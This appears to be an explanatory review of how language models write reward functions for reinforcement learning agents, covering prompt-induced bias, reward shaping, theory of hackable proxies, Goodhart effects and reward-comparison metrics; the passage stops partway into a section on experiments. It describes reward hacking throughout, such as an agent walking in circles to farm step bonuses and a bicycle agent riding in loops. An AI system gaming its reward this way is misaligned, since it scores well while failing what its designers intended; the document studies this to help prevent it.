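# Biases when language models write reward functions for reinforcement learning agents

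## How a language model's reward function trains an agent, and where bias can enter

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to get a higher score. The score comes from a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step of the program's behaviour. People wrote these rules by hand for decades, and since 2023 researchers have also had large language models write them. A person describes a task in ordinary language, the model turns the description into code, and a second, usually much smaller program trains with that code as its reward function until it scores well. Researchers have tried this on robot hands, walking machines, simulated traffic, insulin dosing and pandemic rules.

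Bias here means a systematic tilt in one direction rather than random variation between runs. It can enter this process at two points. The wording of the request can tilt the reward code that the model writes, and training can then push the agent towards whatever that code rewards, including things nobody asked for.

### The basic concepts, on one small task

DoorKey is a puzzle from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds used as test environments. A program solves it by finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal, in that order. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses an eight-by-eight version that contains every part of a reinforcement learning problem.

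The agent is the program that makes the decisions, and the environment is everything it acts on, here the walls, the key and the door. The state is the situation at a given moment. In DoorKey the agent sees only part of the state, namely the type, colour and condition of whatever is in each cell of a seven-by-seven window. At every step the agent takes one of seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle, or done. It chooses according to its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. An episode is one attempt at the puzzle.

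After each action the agent receives a reward, r. Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and Wang and colleagues set it at 0.99. Suppose that an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Reaching the goal at step 50 gives a return of about 0.61, while reaching it at step 100 gives about 0.37, so the quicker route has the higher return. Over thousands of episodes, the training algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that came before higher returns, and it has no other information about what the person wants.

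### Why rewards are hard to write by hand

A reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else expresses the task exactly, but it hardly works. An untrained agent moves more or less at random and almost never gets through key, door and goal in order, so it almost never receives a reward to learn from. With only the puzzle's own end reward, Wang and colleagues' agents were solving 2.3% of episodes at the end of a 3,000-episode training run (ten runs, standard deviation 1.1 percentage points). The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards, such as 0.2 for picking up the key, to guide the agent towards the goal. Each added reward or penalty requires a decision that the person never meant to make, such as whether the key is worth a fifth of the goal or whether the agent should lose points for being slow.

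The problem is worse in tasks with conflicting aims. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) used a simulated pandemic in which the agent tightens or loosens lockdown rules, and two reward functions that an earlier team had designed for it. One balances the strictness of the rules against infection rates. The other rewards strict, steady rules even when infections are low. Someone who asks for "lockdown regulations" could mean either.

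Some aims have no obvious numerical formula. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a "versatile" negotiator. In a poll cited in *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the rewards they had designed were sub-optimal.

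### From a request to a behaviour

A language model writes a reward function from a prompt that contains the task wording, a description of the environment and a set of coding rules. In their fullest prompt for DoorKey, Wang and colleagues explain that action 0 is a left turn and action 5 is toggle, and list the variables that the code may read. They also advise the model to prefer one-time milestones to repeated rewards and to keep the bonuses subordinate to success at the task. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes the environment as a set of Python classes and adds helper functions and, in some runs, a worked example from a similar task.

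Much of the rest of the prompt consists of technical requirements. The prompt in *MLREF* (2026), a method for reusing pieces of reward code, requires the code to be compatible with a particular compiler and new variables to be on the right device. Its first line describes the model as "a reward engineer trying to write reward functions". The prompt in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) opens with the same sentence, including the same grammatical error. If that sentence affects the code, it does so in both systems.

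The model writes the reward function as a program. In one DoorKey run, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote a function that kept the puzzle's own reward and added four terms: 0.2 the first time the agent picked up the key, 0.25 the first time it opened the door, 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, and a small penalty late in the episode. Wang and colleagues' software tests each function on dummy inputs and has the model write a new one if it crashes. Xie and colleagues found that running the code and returning the error messages to the model cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. These checks only catch code that fails to run, so a function that runs but rewards the wrong thing still gets through.

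The agent then trains with the reward function. Using Haiku's draft, it solved 29% of the puzzles in a 500-episode trial, a result nobody could have predicted from the code.

The chain therefore has a writing stage, in which the language model turns the prompt into a reward function, and a training stage, in which the agent learns to maximise that function. This function is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the intended reward, the function that would express exactly what the person wants. The intended reward is simple in DoorKey, but usually nobody has written it down, which is why the person asked a language model for a reward function.

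### What counts as bias at each stage

At the writing stage, bias is a systematic shift in the code when the wording of the instruction changes. Some shifts are appropriate, since a person who adds "use the door handles" to "open the cabinet" has supplied new information and should get different code. A shift is a problem when two wordings mean the same thing to the person but consistently lead to different rewards. For example, Xie and colleagues consider "clean up the desk" to express the same intent as a longer instruction to pick up the items on the desk and put them in the drawer below. They say the short one makes learning harder because the long one supplies intermediate goals.

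A model that gets the same prompt twice may write two different reward functions, so comparing one draft from each wording would prove nothing about the effect of wording. Wang and colleagues had Haiku write a DoorKey reward in one shot, with no feedback from training, in each of ten runs. Average success was 58.3% with a standard deviation of 47.3 points, so most runs must have ended near complete success or near complete failure. They also trained agents on each of five reward functions with each of five random seeds. Differences between the functions accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in results, though with so few functions the interval runs from 66% to 100%. A fair test of wording therefore needs many drafts of each version, and the difference between versions has to be large compared with the variation within each.

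Comparing prompts will not reveal a bias that appears under every wording. Detecting it requires a known intended reward, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept such rewards for testing. They prompted the model, Gemini 3, with no description of the goal, a realistic description of the kind a careful person might write, or a "privileged" description that another model wrote after seeing the intended reward's code.

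At the training stage, bias means a trained policy that scores well on the proxy reward and badly on the intended one. Gaining proxy reward in a way that lowers the intended reward is called reward hacking. In Wang and colleagues' DoorKey experiments, one reward function gave 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles, collected a high score and solved about 5% of the puzzles. An agent that scores badly on both rewards has just failed to learn, perhaps because the bonuses were too small or the training too short.

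A change in the reward code may not change what the agent learns. Doubling every reward, for example, changes the code but leaves the ranking of behaviours the same. Conversely, a reward function can look sensible on a quick reading and still contain one bonus that ruins the training.

### What a prompt can tilt in the code

The prompt can influence which variables a reward function includes, how the code combines them, how much weight each one carries, and whether the agent receives a bonus once or at every step.

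Loose wording does the most obvious damage in the choice of variables. When Xie and colleagues asked for a reward that would make a simulated four-legged robot lie down, the instruction didn't specify which way up the torso should be, and the trained robot lay the wrong way. After a user watched the video and pointed this out, the next version of the code took orientation into account. The description of the environment also limits which variables the code can use. The prompt in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* supplies an environment class and restricts the code's inputs to that class's attributes. If hospital capacity isn't one of them, the code can't use it, however the request is worded.

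How the code combines its variables is less visible and can matter as much. A sum, unlike a product, lets a surplus in one term make up for a shortfall in another. The formula inside a single term can also contradict its label, which a reader who skims the variable names would miss. Ma and colleagues print a reward function for a robot hand that turns an object, with an "angular velocity penalty" that by its name should discourage spinning the object too fast. The penalty is zero below a speed of 0.5. Above 0.5, it equals exp(−5(v − 0.5)), where v is the speed. This is 1 just past the threshold, 0.08 at a speed of 1, and under 0.01 at a speed of 1.5. As printed, the function penalises moderately fast spinning much more than very fast spinning.

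Weights determine how much each term counts when terms conflict. The same robot-hand function gives rotation a weight of 0.5 and the distance between fingertips and object a weight of 0.3, then subtracts 0.2 times the penalty. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write the general form as r = w·φ, where φ is a list of measured features and w is a list of weights. For the pandemic task, the features might be the share of people in critical condition and the severity of the current rules. Two people could agree on every feature and still disagree completely about the weights. A word like "cautious" in a prompt indicates which direction to shift the weights but not how far, so the model has to make up the amount.

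A small reward repeated at every step can outweigh a larger one-time bonus. Haiku's 0.2 for picking up the key can add at most 0.2 to the return. Its 0.01 per step for holding the key, with a discount factor of 0.99, adds up over a long episode to 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, four times the bonus for opening the door. The same calculation explains the agent that walked in circles. If the goal is worth 1 and every step is a forward step, an agent that never finishes collects 0.02 per step, for a total of 2. An agent that solves the puzzle by reaching the goal at step 50 collects only 1.40, with 0.79 from step bonuses and 0.61 from the goal.

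### Two neighbouring methods, and a short history

Language models can also supply rewards without writing any code. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024), a review of the field, credits Kwon and colleagues with the first use of a large language model for reward design. They had GPT-3 score an agent's behaviour directly. The prompt contained a description of the task, the user's examples or stated objective, a text account of what the agent had just done, and a question about whether this met the objective. A small program converted the yes or no answer into a 1 or a 0. The standard of judgement stays inside the model, so there is no formula to check.

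Preference learning, the basis of the "reinforcement learning from human feedback" that companies use on chatbots, works differently. People compare pairs of behaviours, and a neural network learns scores that predict their choices, commonly on the assumption that the probability of preferring behaviour 1 to behaviour 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)), where R₁ and R₂ are the two scores. Another difference, which Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, is that reward functions written by language models typically train smaller agents in complex environments, and seldom the language models themselves. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' own method combines the two approaches. A language model writes the features φ, and the weights w are then learned from preferences over imagined outcomes, so the prompt's wording can still bias φ, but w comes from the preferences.

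Language models began writing reward code in steps, each of which gave the model more to decide. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, June 2023) had GPT-4 fill in a template. The reward was a negative weighted sum of terms that people had defined in advance, each measuring how far some quantity, such as the robot's body height, was from a target. The model chose the targets and the weights. The system reliably handled 90% of 17 simulated robot tasks, against 50% for a baseline that called ready-made skills. A planning algorithm found the movements in real time, so there was no training stage like the one described above.

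*Text2Reward* followed in September, using free-form code for the rewards and training agents on them with reinforcement learning. On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, GPT-4's rewards matched or beat those of human experts in success rate and learning speed, with five training seeds per task. In October, *Eureka* replaced the worked examples and tidied-up description with extracts from the simulator's source code, and searched over many candidate rewards written by GPT-4. Its rewards beat the experts' on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Free-form code let the model choose all four of the features above. According to *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), later systems differ mainly in what triggers a revision of the code and what feedback the revision uses.

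### Will plain language replace reward engineering?

Encouraged by these results, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue in *The End of Reward Engineering* that writing rewards by hand is becoming obsolete, especially where many agents have to cooperate. In their view, turning an intention into numbers always loses something. "Collaborate efficiently" covers sensible division of work, smooth handovers and recovery from mistakes, and a hand-written sum of weighted terms omits most of that. They argue that a language model can supply what an engineer would leave out because it has learned a great deal about what efficient collaboration looks like. They also claim that language objectives are inherently better aligned with human intent.

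The agent still trains on numbers, however, so someone has to decide how heavily to penalize a collision relative to a delay. If the person does not, the language model does, in code that the person may never read. Su and colleagues' main evidence is also weaker on this point than it looks, because the search in *Eureka* could consult a "fitness function", a measure of success at each task that people had already programmed. Beating the experts this way shows that a language model is good at finding a trainable reward for a goal that already exists in code, but not whether a sentence of English can specify the goal. The locomotion tasks in *Text2Reward* come closer to testing that, since no expert reward existed and people judged the videos. The robot that lay down the wrong way up was trained on one of these tasks.

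Su and colleagues acknowledge that "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, keeping out of each other's way or actively helping. They add that the same model may write substantially different rewards under different prompts, and that the effect of paraphrasing still needs research. Kwon and colleagues had begun to study this on a small scale in 2023, using GPT-3 to score a negotiation task directly. They replaced the word "stubborn" with synonyms and varied the examples and explanations. The scores were fairly robust, and the quality of the explanations mattered most. This is mildly reassuring, but a yes-or-no verdict can vary far less than a page of code.

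Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, raise the opposite worry, that a language model's inherent biases may pass into the rewards it designs and lead to poor or harmful behaviour. They add that work on reducing bias has mostly dealt with demographic, cultural and political beliefs, while task-specific biases remain understudied. They report no experiment of their own.

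Kwon and colleagues' paper contains one hint of what a task-specific bias might look like. They asked GPT-3 which outcomes of well-known two-player games met a stated objective, such as equal payoffs. Stating the objective improved its accuracy by 48% on average when the games had their usual payoffs and by 36% when the payoffs were shuffled. They suspect that the standard versions appeared in the model's training text. The test used three seeds and a model that is now several generations old, and it again involved scoring outcomes, not writing code.

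One remedy Cao and colleagues suggest is to combine reward functions from several language models so that their individual biases cancel out. This works to the extent that the models err in different directions. If the models were trained on much the same text and given the same standard prompt, averaging their rewards will remove random variation but keep the biases they share.

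## What theory says about optimising a reward that is only approximately right

A written reward function will rarely match the intended reward exactly, even if many language models contribute to it. Whether a near match is good enough is partly a mathematical question, which researchers were studying long before language models wrote rewards. Most of their results concern what can go wrong when an agent maximises one reward function in place of another, so they apply to any proxy reward, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

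### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J₁(π) be the average return of policy π under the intended reward, and J₂(π) its average return under the proxy. The two rewards form a hackable pair if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and the intended reward form a hackable pair if switching from some policy π′ to another policy π raises the proxy return and lowers the intended one. If no such switch exists, the pair is unhackable, and an agent that improves on the proxy never gets worse at what the person wants.

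Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is safe, because the owner never prefers a set of clean rooms that the proxy ranks lower. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more to the owner. Whether a proxy with the wrong weights is safe depends on how wrong they are. Giving 1 point per room is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen on the proxy (2 to 1) but lower on the intended reward (2.5 to 3).

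Even the safe proxies fail once the robot can choose at random which rooms to clean. Under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, a robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else scores 0.5. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time scores 0.4, though it gives its owner 1.4 clean rooms on average, compared with 0.5 from the first robot.

A general theorem explains this. It applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions when all stochastic policies are allowed, meaning those that assign probabilities to actions, as the DoorKey agent's does. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return, which makes it useless for training. Any useful proxy that only approximates the intended reward's ranking of policies is therefore hackable.

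A policy's average return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits counting for less. Each policy is therefore a point in a space whose coordinates are these counts, and each reward function is the direction in which its return rises fastest. Unless two reward functions point in exactly the same direction, leaving aside differences that no policy can affect, some direction raises one return and lowers the other. Stochastic policies fill a solid region of the space, because their probabilities can change by any small amount. From any policy inside the region, a small enough step in that direction therefore reaches another policy with a higher return on one reward function and a lower return on the other.

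Restricting the set of policies helps only if the remaining policies no longer fill a solid region. Suppose that training reliably finds policies within some small margin of the best proxy return, so that policies with lower proxy returns can be ignored. The remaining policies still fill a small solid region, so the theorem still applies. It also applies to policies that are almost, but not quite, deterministic.

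For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy always exists. Because the policies are separate points, one can gradually tilt the direction of the reward function until two policies with different returns become tied, and stop there, before any ranking reverses. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem slightly by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line, since a tie between two of them would then be a tie between all. The deterministic policies of a finite environment form such a set, but the room for error can be tiny. An environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies, which make six pairs, and a proxy can tie only one pair before it becomes useless.

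*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the argument from rewards to simulators. Even when the reward function is perfect, an inaccurate simulator can cause the same reversal, making the policy that is worse in reality look better in simulation. Here even a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee that a safe approximation exists. Most agents with model-written rewards train in simulators, so a correct reward isn't enough to rule out this problem.

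### How much the theorem proves

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability may be too strict, and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Two rewards are hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite order, even if the difference is minute or no agent would ever learn either policy. For example, a dishwashing reward ranks solving climate change below cleaning a plate, but this hardly matters because an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change.

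*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive and offers another. It starts from a reference policy, whose behaviour is already known, and considers only proxies that correlate with the intended reward on that policy's behaviour. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less intended reward than the reference policy. Under this definition, an agent that falls a little short of the ideal no longer counts as hacking.

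This is closer to what people usually mean by the term, and it works well for a chatbot, where the model before training is an obvious reference. A DoorKey agent starts out moving at random, so with its starting policy as the reference, a reward function would pass if training on it did no worse than random movement. That test is too weak to be useful. Someone would first have to supply a decent policy, and people often ask for a reward function because they don't have such a policy.

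### Shaping with a guarantee

One kind of change to a reward is safe by construction. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that a designer can add a term of the following form to any reward without changing which policy is best:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before an action, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor. The potential Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state, such as how close the agent is to its goal. The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses reward when it moves back.

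The proof works because the added terms cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The second step, discounted once, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first. Later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent has no control over the starting state, so every policy's average return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) writes out this proof for tasks that run indefinitely and shows that the whole ranking of behaviours stays the same, provided that the behaviours share the same starting conditions. In a task that ends, the last potential stays in the sum, so the designer has to set it to zero at every ending.

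In DoorKey, a designer could give the states in which the agent holds the key a potential of 0.2 and all others 0. With γ at 0.99, picking up the key adds 0.198 to the reward, each further step with the key subtracts 0.002, and dropping it subtracts 0.2. However often an agent picks up the key and drops it again, its total discounted bonus is exactly zero. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) notes that no cycle through a sequence of states yields a net benefit. Other bonuses do not guarantee this. In a well-known early case, researchers training an agent to ride a bicycle rewarded it for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward forever.

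Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows something more about the environment, any change to a reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplication by a positive number may make a worse policy optimal. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) quotes an earlier result for the case where the environment is known. Two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential-based shaping, and changes that preserve the expected reward of each action in each state. Together with the theorem on hackable pairs, this implies that to write a useful proxy that is unhackable over all stochastic policies, a language model would have to write the intended reward itself, up to these three kinds of change.

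The usual prompts don't require a model to write shaping terms as differences of potentials. Free-form reward code tends to contain distance penalties, bonuses for each step and one-time bonuses, which rarely have that form. Haiku's reward adds 0.01 for every step the agent holds the key, whereas the potential-based version subtracts a small amount. Its one-time bonus for picking up the key also lacks the right form, because the reward function never subtracts any of it later. Such terms lack the guarantee that the optimal policy will stay the same, but they aren't necessarily harmful.

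A designer could ask the model for Φ alone and have fixed code compute the difference. This would rule out loops that earn extra reward, but two problems would remain. First, shaping is only guaranteed to preserve the best policy under the reward it is added to, and in tasks such as the pandemic simulation the model has to write that reward as well. If that reward is wrong, shaping preserves the wrong best policy. Second, the guarantee doesn't cover how long training takes to find the best policy. Wiewiora proved that, for a common family of learning algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates of how valuable each state is. Estimates that start too low can make the search for a goal exponentially longer, so a badly chosen potential can make training impractically slow even though it leaves the best policy unchanged.

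### Goodhart's law during training

Even if a hackable pair of policies exists, training may never come near it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the path that training takes. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For reinforcement learning, it predicts that training on a proxy will first raise the intended reward and then, past some point, lower it.

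Training on a proxy reward can first raise the intended return and then lower it. Suppose a cleaning robot has one hour a day. Cleaning the kitchen takes the full hour, cleaning the attic takes half an hour, and the owner cares only about the kitchen. The proxy gives 1 point for cleaning either room. Training starts with an idle robot, and the quickest way to raise the score is to do more of both at the same rate. The hour is full once two thirds of each room is clean. After that, the score can rise only if the robot moves time from one room to the other. Cleaning the kitchen once takes as long as cleaning the attic twice, so the robot gradually shifts its time to the attic until it cleans the attic twice and the kitchen not at all. The proxy return rises from 0 to 1.33 and then to 2, while the intended return rises from 0 to 0.67 and then falls back to 0.

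If the proxy gives only 0.4 points for the attic, two attics are worth 0.8, less than one kitchen, so training ends with a clean kitchen instead. The proxy is wrong in both cases, but it changes the final behaviour only when it gives the attic more than half as many points as the kitchen.

Karwowski and colleagues give the same explanation in general terms. The visit counts of all possible policies form a shape with flat sides. Training moves roughly in the direction of the proxy until it reaches a side, then moves along that side, changing direction at each new side it meets. If training starts inside the shape and the angle between the proxy and the intended reward is below 90 degrees, the first stretch improves both. Any later stretch may reduce the intended reward, which is more likely with a wider angle or longer training.

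To see how common such drops are, they generated many small environments, including grid worlds, random networks of states and branching trees. In each, they drew two reward functions at random and blended them in different proportions to get ten proxies at various distances from the intended reward. They optimised each proxy with increasing pressure, and the intended reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure counts drops of any size, so the rate of serious failures may be lower. The rewards were also random numbers, and there is no particular reason to expect a language model's mistakes to resemble them.

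Given this geometry, one remedy is to stop training early. If the designer knows an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards, a formula says it is safe to stop when the proxy return gained per unit of movement through the space of visit counts falls below a threshold set by that limit. In the cleaning example, where the angle is 45 degrees, the formula stops training when the hour is full. The robot keeps cleaning two thirds of the kitchen but never learns to clean the last third. With 0.4 points for the attic, the formula also stops training when the hour is full, with 83% of the kitchen clean, although with more training the robot would have cleaned all of it.

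In the experiments, early stopping prevented every drop, but this caution also sacrificed between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Early stopping also requires knowing the angle, which nobody knows for a newly written reward function unless an expert can judge the intended reward on a sample of behaviour.

### Why a low average error is not enough

A reward function with a low average error, measured against people's judgements on a sample of behaviours, doesn't ensure that the policy trained on it will have low regret. Regret is the amount by which the trained policy falls short of the best available policy on the intended reward, and it ultimately matters more than the average error.

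Suppose a reward function is exactly right on 999 of every 1,000 behaviours in the sample and scores the remaining one 10 points too high. Its average error is 0.01 points. If those 10 points make that behaviour the highest-scoring one, training will teach the agent to repeat it, and the error will be 10 points in every episode, a thousand times the sample average.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this mechanism for the learned rewards used on chatbots. Optimisation amplifies the reward's error by concentrating on the places where it is large and positive. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) turns this into a bound that depends on the reward's error on its training data and on a factor that grows as the agent's behaviour moves away from that data. In the example above, the factor is a thousand, because a behaviour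 that made up 0.1% of the sample is now all the agent does.

A reward function written by a language model has no training data of this kind, but the arithmetic applies to the behaviours people used to check it. A reviewer who reads the code probably has ordinary attempts at the task in mind, and a test set contains whatever behaviours somebody recorded. The trained agent may do something that the reviewer didn't imagine and the test set doesn't contain.

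The direction of an error also matters, because training steers the agent towards behaviours whose proxy reward is too high and away from those whose proxy reward is too low. If other good behaviours remain, the worst effect of scoring one too low is that the agent doesn't learn it.

### Errors that do no harm, and some that help

The results so far treat every departure from the intended reward as a risk. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that this is too coarse. They analyse policy gradient training, a widely used method that makes outputs more likely if they score above the agent's current average. In the simplest case, the push on an output y is

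π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the current probability of the output, r(y) is its proxy reward, and V is the current average proxy reward. A positive push raises the score from which the policy calculates the probability of y.

Some errors are harmless because the second factor stays negative. If a terrible output gets the reward of a merely bad one, and that reward is still below the average at the start of training, training will generally move away from the output. Other errors are harmless because the first factor is close to zero. An output that the untrained agent almost never produces has hardly any influence, even if its reward is badly inflated. But in Shang and colleagues' theorem, the initial probability that counts as safe shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so a rare error that has no effect in a short run may matter in a long one.

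More surprisingly, some reward errors speed up training. Suppose that the best output is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and everything else −1. At the start, the agent produces the mediocre output 10% of the time and the best one 0.1% of the time, for an average reward of about −0.82. Training pushes up each output's probability in proportion to that probability times the gap between the output's reward and the average. The push is 0.162 for the mediocre output and 0.0018 for the best one, roughly 90 times smaller. Training therefore shifts probability to the mediocre output and can stay there for a very long time. If a proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the agent avoids this delay and reaches the best output sooner than it would with the correct reward. Similarly, giving a bad but common output a middling reward can slow training even if it never causes reward hacking.

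These proofs cover a single decision, a simple type of policy and exact calculation of the average reward. Shang and colleagues also ran experiments with fewer simplifications, training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on instructions with two requirements. When one requirement was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success could teach it both. They also found cases in which partial rewards worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed.

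They also tried to build a better test of reward quality by ignoring ranking mistakes that should be harmless according to the theory. They trained four language models with 13 learned rewards and compared the test's scores with how much each model improved. The new test usually predicted improvement better than plain ranking accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Knowing which errors should matter in theory is evidently far from enough to pick the best reward function in advance.

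The effect of an error in reward code depends on how the agent behaves before training. All-or-nothing rewards work only if the agent sometimes succeeds by chance, which rules them out in DoorKey. But an untrained agent there takes many forward steps, so a bonus for those steps affects learning immediately, which helps explain the agent that walked in circles.

### Scores for agreement between rewards

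If some errors matter much more than others, a single number for how good a proxy is will hide a lot. The measure that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use on model-written rewards is the trajectory alignment coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced. A trajectory is the record of what happened in one episode. The coefficient compares two rankings of the same trajectories, for example a person's ranking and the ranking by return under a reward function, and applies a standard statistic called Kendall's tau-b:

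(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X and Y count the pairs tied in only one ranking. Without ties, the formula is the share of pairs on which the rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) keeps the formula and the range. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant leaves the score unchanged, and so does potential-based shaping if the trajectories share the same starting conditions.

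Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. A successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A driving style that succeeds nine times out of ten and crashes otherwise has an average return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, though most people would prefer to stay parked. The reward's ranking of the four options agrees with most people's on five of the six possible pairs. The coefficient is the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

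With more trajectories, a fatal mistake can almost vanish. Take 500 behaviours, of which a proxy ranks 499 in the correct order and puts the very worst one first. There are 500 × 499/2 = 124,750 pairs. The misplaced behaviour is in the wrong order with each of the other 499, and the remaining 124,251 pairs are right, so the coefficient is

(124,251 − 499)/124,750 ≈ 0.992.

A proxy's rank correlation with the true reward can be close to perfect even when a perfect optimiser of the proxy would pick the worst behaviour of all. The correlation can also be very low when the optimiser would pick the best. For example, a proxy that ranks the best of 500 behaviours first and the other 499 in reverse order has a coefficient of −0.992. The coefficient gives every pair of behaviours the same weight, while the result of training depends mostly on the top of the ranking.

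The coefficient also depends on which trajectories are sampled. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took their 500 from successive stages of training on the intended reward. This training doesn't push an agent towards tricks that only the proxy rewards, so the sample may not contain the worst behaviour, and the coefficient could then be a perfect 1. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied sample, with trajectories from agents partly trained on different reward functions. In a small grid world, they found that scores from 12 such trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200. Adding trajectories from an agent trained on the proxy would be a more direct check, but it requires the training run that a quick score is meant to avoid.

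Two other measures compare the reward functions themselves. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) removes any potential-based shaping, then calculates how strongly the two rewards correlate over a spread of states and actions. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) also removes the other differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies. A STARC distance of zero means that the two rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues proved that a STARC distance sets both an upper and a lower limit on the worst possible regret, relative to the range of returns in the task, and that EPIC does not. In 49,152 comparisons of random rewards in small random environments, STARC's correlation with actual regret was 0.856 and EPIC's was 0.778 when both measured distance the same way.

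The upper limit on regret is the distance multiplied by a constant, and the constant can be large. For example, suppose the 500 behaviours are 500 actions in a single state. The intended reward gives them 1 to 500 points, and the proxy differs only in giving the worst one 501. The EPIC distance is then about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the simplest STARC distance is about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2. Both look small, but a perfect optimiser of the proxy picks the worst action, so its regret is the maximum possible. STARC distances can also be hard to estimate. For a simulated robot arm, sampling gave a distance of about 0.9 between a reward and a shaped version of it, when the true distance is zero, although the estimates did put five reward functions in the expected order.

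EPIC and STARC also require the intended reward in code, so they can mostly be used only in experiments. The coefficient can be calculated using only a person's ranking of recorded behaviours.

### Two questions for experiments

None of these theorems predicts how often a language model will write a reward function with a dangerous error. That probably depends on patterns the model learned from its training text. Dangerous rewards could be common if it tends to add a bonus for every step, but rare if it tends to keep the task's own reward and add small rewards for a few milestones. The frequency can only be measured by counting errors across many drafts, and it may vary with the model and the prompt.

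Theory also cannot predict whether an agent will learn to exploit an error in its reward function during a particular training run. Skalse and colleagues deliberately make no assumption about how training proceeds, because the behaviour of current algorithms is hard to predict and agents often settle on policies that are far from the best for the proxy. With a weak algorithm or a short run, training may end before the agent finds the exploit, so a reward function can look safe in a 500-episode trial and fail when a stronger agent trains on it for longer.

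## Experiments that change the prompt and measure the reward function

A direct test of the effect of wording would give one model several prompts with the same meaning and compare many reward functions from each. The published experiments each have part of this design. Some vary how much the prompt tells the model about the goal, while others vary the description of the environment or add a single instruction. Very few change only the words and keep the meaning fixed.

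### Variation when the prompt stays the same

Wang and colleagues found that agents' success on the eight-by-eight DoorKey puzzle depended almost entirely on which of a model's drafts they were trained on, even when the drafts came from a single prompt. When they trained agents on one reward function by Claude Haiku 4.5 with ten random seeds, the success rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. When they kept the training seed fixed and used ten different functions, the standard deviation was 47.5 points.

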